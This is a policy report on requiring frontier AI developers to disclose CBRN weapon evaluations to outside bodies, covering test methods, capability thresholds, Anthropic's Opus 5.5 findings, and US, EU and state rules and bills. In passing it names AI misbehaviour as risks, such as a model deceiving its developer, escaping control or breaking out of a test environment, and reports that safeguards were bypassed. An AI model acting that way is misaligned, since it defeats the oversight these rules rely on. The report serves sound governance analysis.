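# Mandatory disclosure of CBRN model evaluations to external bodies: design options and obstacles

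## What CBRN evaluations are and why outsiders would review them

A CBRN evaluation tests how far an AI model could help someone develop, acquire or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The companies that build frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time) run these tests mostly before release and interpret the results themselves. Since at least 2024, researchers have proposed that the companies give the results to an outside body that can check them. How much that body could check depends on the kind of test.

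AI companies do not give the four kinds of CBRN weapon equal attention. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares the safety policies of twelve companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, for example, list all four kinds of weapon among the threats they test for. OpenAI and Meta list chemical and biological weapons, and the Emirati company G42 lists only biological weapons.

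### Four kinds of test

The cheapest kind of evaluation is an exam. Specialists write questions on subjects such as virology or laboratory method, the model answers them, and the developer scores the answers against a key or human experts' results. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) covers several of these: questions on weapons knowledge, virology questions that go beyond text, and LAB-Bench, an open set of biology research questions. (A system card is the public report a company issues with a new model, and it usually summarises the safety tests.) The specialists' work is mostly done once, and rerunning the exam then takes little besides computing time. A low score is reassuring if the company tried hard enough to get a high one. A high score is much less conclusive, because someone who has never worked in a laboratory may be unable to act on a correct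 answer.

In a multi-step task, the model gets data, tools and a goal, and does a piece of work instead of answering a question. A program or a specialist then scores the product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two sets of safeguards, includes a task of this kind on modelling and designing RNA sequences. Such tasks are closer to real research than an exam is, and they can measure separately the skills that an exam combines. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), which summarises the company's system cards, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 beat two of Anthropic's larger models at predicting the properties of RNA sequences but did poorly at using the predictions to design new ones. The expense comes from building the task and finding a fair way to score it.

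In expert red teaming, a specialist works with the model in a long, open-ended session. The specialist tries to get dangerous help from it, or to do hard science with it, and reports where it was useful and where it went wrong. Companies use this method to assess qualities that have no good metric, such as whether the model's ideas are new or its scientific judgment is sound. It takes a lot of time from experts who are scarce, and two experts may disagree.

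The most direct test is a controlled trial with human participants. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), one indicator in the advocacy group's survey of seven companies, describes how Anthropic ran one. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The trial tested only written planning. With ten people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the two averages is close to one standard deviation of the individual scores, so a trial this size could detect a large effect but easily miss a moderate one. The other six companies in the survey had reported no such trial. Laboratory trials,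 in which novices do the physical work, are rarer still.

Of the four kinds of evaluation, exams and multi-step tasks are automated and cost less than expert sessions and trials, which need people. A developer will not run the more expensive kinds for every model. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, reasoning that the model was not at the frontier.

### From a test result to a release decision

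Companies want these evaluations to measure uplift, the improvement in a person's performance with the model over the same person's performance with other resources. In a trial, they estimate it by subtracting the average score of the group without the model from the average score of the group with it. The result depends on what the comparison group may use, and companies disagree about that. According to METR, OpenAI's policy sets the baseline at the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's sets it at a world without generative AI. Anthropic's trial used internet access as its baseline. A model will probably show more uplift over the tools of 2021 than over an internet that includes other chatbots, so an uplift figure means little to a reader who does not know the baseline.

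A second complication is elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test, through prompting, tools, extra training or removal of refusals. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and a test that triggered those refusals would measure them instead of the model's capabilities. Anthropic therefore has "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack safeguards, for testing. A low score alone does not show whether a model is harmless or the elicitation was weak. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison contained a commitment on elicitation.

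Developers decide whether to release a model by comparing its evaluation results with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises, or is legally required, to apply stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities, such as refusal training, output filters and checks on who holds an account. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer adds the matching safeguards before release, or holds the model back if they are not ready. Nine of the twelve policies had such thresholds, and nine had conditions for halting a deployment.

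The weak point in these evaluations is the comparison of results with the company's threshold. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold, for instance, if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, but most companies describe their thresholds in words, as OpenAI does, and a test score alone can't establish whether help is "meaningful". Company employees usually decide whether, for example, a strong virology score and two lukewarm expert reports are enough to meet the threshold.

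### A worked example: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, is a recent example. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons; its 2025 policy also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. A model past CB-1 could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model past CB-2 could functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as past CB-1 but not CB-2.

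For CB-1, Anthropic found Opus 5.5 about as capable as earlier models that it already treated, as a precaution, as past the threshold. It did not claim to have shown that Opus 5.5 gives novices significant help. Anthropic has taken this approach since May 2025, when it could not rule out this level of uplift for Claude Opus 4 and released it under stronger safeguards. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still calls it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold. If this approach is mistaken, it errs on the side of caution, so an outside reviewer would have little reason to dispute it.

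A reviewer would want to check the CB-2 finding, because a mistake there would leave a dangerous model with too little protection. Opus 5.5 performed similarly to Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and expert red teaming found that it had not improved on the older model's weaknesses. It produced few original ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice. Anthropic concluded that such a model cannot substitute for a scarce specialist.

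That seems a reasonable reading, but it depends heavily on the finding for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had judged partly by its modest gains over Mythos 5. In the June card for Mythos 5, the company had called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", adding that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. Anthropic then extended the finding for Opus 5.5 and its siblings to Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, largely because these two models are less capable. So a reviewer checking the newest and smallest of these models would end up asking for the evidence from June. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to company policy, so the June and September findings may not use the same definition.

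Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with real-time classifiers (automated filters) and expanded biology safeguards that also restrict dual-use research, which is work that could be used for good or harm. Organisations whose research is hindered can apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program (Help Net Security, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI*, 2026).

The threshold findings did not determine this package. In July Anthropic had reached the same CB-1 finding for Claude Opus 5 and also placed it short of CB-2, yet gave it narrower biology safeguards. Sonnet 5.5 got the narrower set too, because Anthropic estimated that its abilities in novel-weapons work were well below those of Opus 5.5. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asked why Fable needs the stricter biology filters if Opus 5 can do without them. Safeguards also change after release. *Anthropic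 loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. None of this is improper, and some of it is probably sensible, but an outsider who knows only which thresholds a model has crossed cannot work out which safeguards it will have.

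### Publishing, submitting, testing and auditing

People use "external review" for at least four different arrangements, and a good deal of confusion follows.

- Publishing means that the company prints its results for anyone to read, and chooses what to print. System cards do this. So do Anthropic's risk reports, which the company expects to issue every three to six months and which, as Anthropic explains, go beyond the cards by covering its security controls and safeguards as well as the models.
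- Submitting means that the company hands a package of results and supporting evidence to a particular body, including material it could not publish. The reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They do not need to touch the model.
- Outside testing means that another organisation gets access to the model and runs tests of its own.
- Auditing means checking whether the company kept its own rules: whether it ran the tests it had promised, at the time it had promised, and acted on the results.

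Anthropic published a system card for Opus 5.5 and let outsiders test the model before release. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names Frontier Design and METR among them. METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days under an unpaid agreement, and it examined whether the model would speed up AI research, not whether it could help with weapons. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR also stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its work was not an audit. The phrase "tested by external evaluators" therefore shouldn't be taken to mean that METR independently confirmed the CB-2 finding.

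Published evidence also has limits. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1 from public material, noted that the finding depended on human-intensive evaluations. Outsiders are least able to repeat those tests, and a summary of an expert's impressions is a poor substitute for the expert's notes. Compulsory submission would give reviewers the notes, but it would not reveal that the company had never run a test, or had run one badly and described it well. Many designs for compulsory submission therefore include elements of testing or auditing.

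### The case for compulsion and the case against

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) set out an early detailed version of the idea. It covers frontier AI in general, with biosecurity as one of two worked examples, and mainly proposes sending different information to different recipients. Only government would receive details of training and of upcoming models. Reports on test results, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own.

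The biosecurity list applies the same split. Only government would see which biology data went into training, while all three groups would see the results of tests for weapons-related abilities. This is slightly odd, since a record of exactly where a model helps seems at least as dangerous in a rival's hands as a list of datasets. Kolt and colleagues partly address this risk by requiring the experts to have strong information security and by letting developers show dangerous capabilities to only some government agencies. They thought the scheme could start as a voluntary one or be written into law, and legislators in California and the EU have since made some disclosure compulsory.

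The simplest argument for mandatory disclosure is that developers evaluate their own models and profit when those models pass. That alone would justify only better publication or an audit. But the most informative results are hazardous to publish, since a transcript in which a model solves a difficult step also contains the solution, so outsiders would have to review them in private. Developers also lack some of the knowledge needed to judge these results, because governments classify much of what they know about nuclear weapons and about what hostile groups are trying to do. Kolt and colleagues expected that national-security experts who received a worrying report might propose further tests. They also point out that a developer may be reluctant to expose itself unless its competitors must do the same, which is why an invitation to disclose would not be enough.

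One objection to outside review comes from the same hazard. Each extra copy of a dangerous result creates another opportunity for theft, and Kolt and colleagues list interception and misuse by the recipients among the obstacles. Preparing a submission also takes staff that some developers lack. Review can also take too long to keep up with releases. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within September and October 2026, and at that pace a month-long review of each model would overlap with the next. Some people worry more about false reassurance than delay. If a reviewing body lacked the capacity to analyse what it received, the public would still trust the model more because it had been reviewed, even though hardly any checking had taken place.

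The most awkward objection in the 2024 paper is that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some companies from testing rigorously. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which would protect companies from liability arising from their reporting. That should ease the fear of lawsuits, but it wouldn't help if a company's main worry is that a bad result will delay a release. In that case, legislators would have to specify which tests the company must run and how much effort it must put into them.

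## What developers must already disclose, and to whom

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, created the first compulsory reporting scheme in the United States. It required AI developers to report the results of their safety tests to the federal government but did not require them to run any tests. The order is no longer in force, and nothing equivalent has replaced it. As of early December 2026, the European Union has the strongest legal claim to developers' CBRN results. California requires companies to publish summaries, and New York soon will. US federal agencies depend on developers' cooperation, though the Trump administration has sometimes pressed hard for it.

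### Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

Section 4.2 of the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from every company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large general-purpose model with abilities that could seriously threaten security. Its first example was a model that substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons. Companies had to report their training plans, who owned the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected against theft, and their red-team results.

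The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to give the government "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on a short list of dangers. The list included helping non-state actors with biological weapons but omitted chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the definition had named them. A company that had run no biological tests could comply by reporting that it had no results.

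A president needs a statute to impose such a duty on private companies, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to keep the armed forces supplied during the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies when he needs it to administer the act, and the Commerce Department had long used this power to survey industries that matter to the military. The administration reasoned that the military would come to depend on AI too, so the government had to know whether American companies could supply safe and reliable models.

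That is a reasonable basis for asking about computing power or protection against theft. It is a weaker basis for asking whether a chatbot could help a terrorist, because that concern is about public danger rather than a shortage of supplies. No court settled whether it was sufficient. The act was attractive because it let the government move quickly, without a vote in Congress. In January 2024, three months after the order, the White House announced that it was already using these powers to compel reports of safety test results.

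In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to notify it each quarter of training runs and computing clusters above set sizes. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the companies' answers would have had to include red-team results and a description of what they had done in response. Submission would have been compulsory, but the proposal contained no procedure for judging the results and gave the bureau no power to delay a model.

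The department never finished the rule. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. The duty was created and ended without a vote in Congress. A later president could try the same route under the Defense Production Act, but most of the act expires every few years unless Congress renews it. That president's successor could also cancel the scheme just as quickly, and a company deciding whether to build a reporting team would know this.

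### Model reports to the EU's AI Office

Article 55 of the EU AI Act legally requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models, to evaluate each model, conduct and document adversarial testing (red teaming), assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Under Article 53 they must also keep technical documentation that includes their evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

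Recital 110, in the preamble, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks among those a provider should consider, but neither article mentions weapons. A recital guides how the law is interpreted but imposes no duty itself. Under the articles alone, a company could argue at length about how much CBRN testing it had to do, and the AI Office would see the results only if it asked for them.

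The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, closes most of this gap for the companies that sign it. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to always assess four systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry covers significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the harm they could do, so it applies to both novices and experts.

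For each covered model, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report and gives the AI Office access to it around the time of release. The report describes the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable. This is the closest arrangement now in operation to submission as defined in the previous section.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed all of it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still meet all the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and must show by other means that it complies. But it has not committed to sending a model report, so the AI Office has to know what to ask for.

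The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could do little about a company that ignored them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines. After four months, it is too early to tell how strictly it will enforce the duties. Although nearly all the developers in question are American, a European office is entitled to a fuller account of their CBRN results than any US agency can demand.

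### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The listed ways a model could contribute include giving "expert-level assistance" in the creation or release of a CBRN weapon.

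SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, and to follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Each company must run the tests its own framework commits it to, rather than a common set listed in the law, so a company with a vague framework has a light obligation.

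The requirements above all concern publication. SB 53 also requires private reporting, but its scope is narrow. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal ..." of their models, meaning use inside the company, by default every three months. CBRN falls within the definition of catastrophic risk, so a summary could cover it. But the main CBRN worry is misuse by outsiders, who mostly get access after release, and the summaries may well focus more on models escaping human control. For a released model, the state is entitled to roughly the same information that the company publishes on its website.

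Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office. Under SB 53, a CBRN incident qualifies only if a catastrophic risk has materialised and caused harm, so a bad evaluation result does not count and a foiled attempt at misuse probably doesn't either. CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, reported on 10 September that Anthropic had shut down several efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic made these efforts public, but if they caused no harm, it probably did not have to report them to the state.

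New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble SB 53, and the two laws now impose much the same duties. Developers must publish a framework, publish summaries for new models and report incidents, with a shorter deadline for incident reports in New York. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

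Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writing in *United States*, introduces annual independent compliance audits from 2028. The state's legislature passed it shortly before the federal proposals of June 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports. An auditor deciding whether a company ran the CBRN tests promised in its framework will presumably need to see the results. That would give a private outsider access to them, but the auditor could confirm that every promised test took place without checking whether the company interpreted the results correctly. Tam also mentions a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

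California may soon go further than both states. Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed SB 813, a framework for independent verification organisations (private assessors that examine developers' safety practices), and AB 1405, a state registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to submit CBRN results to anyone, but recommendations he released on 18 November would. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), in Random Lengths News, reports that the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards and would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The recommendations come from a group of expert advisers, and the legislature would have to turn them into law.

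### Federal testing by agreement

The federal government has tested models since 2024, though no law entitles it to. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI now has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*.

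The agreements provide for outside testing, which is in some ways better than reading the developer's results. But they don't necessarily give CAISI access to the transcripts, expert notes or trial data behind a company's threshold decisions. Developers can also leave or never join, and Meta and Amazon are not among the five that have joined.

CAISI exists by administrative decision. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two House members released in June 2026, would have established it in law, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Even under the draft, CAISI's guidelines and standards would have been voluntary.

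On 2 June 2026, Trump added a second arrangement through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models early. Officials first assess a model with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

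The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", and the order does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Other agencies may join "as appropriate", but the order does not name any health agency or the Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. A model with alarming virology capabilities but mediocre hacking ability would therefore not qualify as a covered frontier model.

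NYU Stern's analysis calls the June order a better basis for a workable mandatory regime than Biden's order, because a government benchmark could measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. That is plausible for cyber capabilities but seems wrong for CBRN, since the June order provides for no CBRN benchmark, while Biden's order at least called for biological red-team results.

The framework's unpublished working details might fill the gap. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies a few days later, and that people expected it to mirror evaluations already under way. If those include CAISI's work on biology and chemistry, the process may include CBRN tests. CBS News reported that the framework was still confidential on 10 September, and that neither the government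 nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether they took part.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, it could conflict with an American company's obligations to the AI Office, or prevent the company from continuing its voluntary testing with the UK AI Security Institute.

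### Whether a release now needs federal approval

Some observers think the voluntary process has become compulsory in practice. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in passing that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They give no evidence for this, so any support for the claim has to come from the events of the summer.

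*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, recounts the events that followed the 2 June order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

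The Brennan Center (2026) describes the June action differently, as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The two accounts are consistent if Anthropic had no reliable way to keep foreigners off a public service, which seems likely. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could have early access to new models, a choice developers had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

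The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank critical of this administration, and Conner wrote both its article and the October piece, so the two give one person's view. But the view isn't confined to the left. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the supposedly voluntary programme had become an involuntary system of preapproval, as its author had predicted.

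A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases by private companies. The June order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal commentary site, points out that the order invokes no statute that could support such a requirement, and expects that courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose one.

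That legal point is valid but limited, because the administration used export controls against Anthropic, not the order. Those controls have their own statutory basis. A company that knows the administration can use them has reason to agree to a "request", which a court can't easily strike down.

Transformer's description is about half right. The administration restricted one leading developer's models and got another to hold back a launch, so any developer would be rash to ignore it now. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process productive. But it is much less clear that every frontier release waits for approval. Anthropic has released several models since September, and because developers don't have to disclose whether they participate, outsiders cannot tell which of those models went through the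 framework or whether an official could have stopped their release.

The answer may matter less for CBRN results than it seems. The Center for American Progress traces the whole sequence to the hacking abilities that Anthropic announced for Mythos in April. An official who can delay a model because of its cyber capabilities has leverage to ask for its biology results too, but no published rule requires the official to ask or the company to answer.

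### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement of 29 September, does cover biology and chemistry ("super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI). The signatories are Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which some reports list under its parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), companies are to have internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team is to check that these controls work, and an outside auditor and a board committee are to provide further oversight.

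On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy, and asked it for a report within 120 days. The Force met the signatories on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed at the meeting to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. Hashim and colleagues call the 31 December date a deadline that the Force set, whereas the White House presents it as something the companies agreed to, but the difference is slight because there is no penalty for missing it.

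Each company is also to announce a roadmap for its technical controls by the end of December. The passage describing these controls is the most relevant to CBRN, but CNA quotes only part of it. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes more. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its quotation matches CNA's where they overlap. In the longer quotation, the controls cover critical areas "including cybersecurity and biosecurity" and are meant to keep models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. That describes a model breaking out of its test environment, which has little to do with a person asking a model for help with a pathogen, so an auditor could take biosecurity to be a minor part of the job.

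Under the reported terms, the auditor passes nothing to the government. The company hires the auditor, and its own board committee reviews compliance. An auditor may well see CBRN evaluation results from January, which would be new for some of the six companies. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing", which is accurate as far as the evaluation results are concerned.

### Bills before Congress

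Several bills would replace these arrangements with legal duties. Each will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce a lapsed bill in the next Congress, but it must start the legislative process over.

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June and then split it into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

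Under the July text, companies training frontier models would publish information about those models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license these organisations, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). CBRN results would thus reach a private reviewer answerable to a public authority. The incident reports would add little, because a worrying test result alone would not trigger one. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, three of the four triggers are unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of the developer and loss of control, and the fourth requires harm.

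The July text also barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". A weak federal law could then have left less disclosure in place than before. Trahan changed course on 19 November. Her revised version would displace weaker state laws but keep more protective ones, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A week later she had issued a section-by-section summary but no bill text. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, although Trahan says they are still talking.

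Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act around the beginning of December. It would require developers to obtain a licence before releasing any advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations for the assessments, but developers seeking a licence would have a much stronger motive to give them complete evidence.

The SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside the companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promised mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency, with states free to go further. A discussion draft followed within about two weeks. Hashim and colleagues,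 who consider it the strongest of the three bills, report that government evaluators would test models before any deployment, including internal use. Officials working inside the company would be well placed to notice tests that the developer had skipped or run badly.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. Their criticism seems right, because Anthropic's confidence in its CB-2 findings fell noticeably in less than 18 months.

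An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. The choice of department makes some sense for CBRN because the Department of Energy already employs people who know about nuclear weapons.

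None of these bills had become law by early December, and little time remains to pass them. Obernolte had spoken of a combined bill that could reach the House floor in December. The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both the scope and the timing of any law as uncertain.

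### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Binding? | CBRN information that moves | To whom | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and proposed Commerce rule | Yes, through the Defense Production Act | Results of any red-team tests, including on biological weapons | Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025; rule never final |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Evaluation results on request; serious incidents | AI Office | In force; Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
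| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary to sign | Model report with CBRN evaluations, safeguards and reasons for release | AI Office | In operation for signatories |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Published summaries; summaries of risks from internal use; incidents | Public; Office of Emergency Services | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Published framework and summaries; incidents | Public; office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
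| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Probably the evidence needed to check compliance | Independent auditor | Audits begin in 2028 |
| CAISI agreements | No | Access to models, from which CAISI produces its own results | CAISI | Five developers |
| Executive Order 14409 and testing framework | No | Model access for cyber tests; no CBRN provision in the order | NSA and other federal agencies | Framework complete since August, unpublished |
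| White House Accord | No | Whatever the auditor examines on biosecurity and chemical threats | Company's own auditor and board committee | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Would be | Published information; evidence for outside review; incidents | Public; licensed verification organisations; Commerce Department | July text in House committee; text of revision still to come on 26 November |
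| MONITOR Act | Would be | Probably the evidence needed for a release licence | Verification organisations; new Commerce regulator | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Would be | Results of the government's own tests inside companies | Commerce Department | Discussion draft |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Would be | The model itself, for testing | Department of Energy | Pending in the Senate |

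## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A disclosure rule must specify which developers have to submit results, and for which models. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, count this among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Most laws and bills use numerical thresholds, usually for the computing power used to train a model and sometimes also for the developer's revenue or spending. Regulators can check these figures easily, but the figures don't measure whether a model can help someone make a CBRN weapon.

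### Why the rule has to reach competitors

Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and only one sends its CBRN results to outside reviewers. If the review takes a month, that company loses a month of sales to the other. It has also given people it does not control a written account of the most dangerous things its product can do. A leak or an alarmed official would hurt only the company that reported.

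Developers could realistically worry that disclosing a evaluation result will alarm an official. The June export controls on Anthropic's models followed a report that people could bypass the models' safeguards (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). The suspension lasted nearly three weeks (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). The case was about hacking, but any developer could see from it that a known weakness may lead to restrictions.

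In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic took one of his proposed steps alone, by promising outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. He said the others would need coordination across the industry and with foreign governments, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Sam Altman soon promised the same access at OpenAI. So companies sometimes give outsiders access before their rivals agree to, and the rivals sometimes follow. Accepting a review that can delay a model is much harder for one company to do alone, because it slows that company's releases. Amodei has a stake in the call for coordination, since Anthropic would gain from a rule that bound its competitors.

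Requiring reports from only some developers also gives poor protection against misuse. A person who wants help with a weapon needs only one capable model, and will look for the one with the weakest safeguards. If five companies fix a serious problem that reviewers found in their models, a sixth company's equally capable, unreviewed model can undo most of the benefit. Partial coverage is still somewhat useful because reviewing the leading models shows what weaker ones will probably be able to do later.

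This argument calls for reviewing every model that could give dangerous help, which is a much smaller group than every model on the market.

### The cost of covering too much

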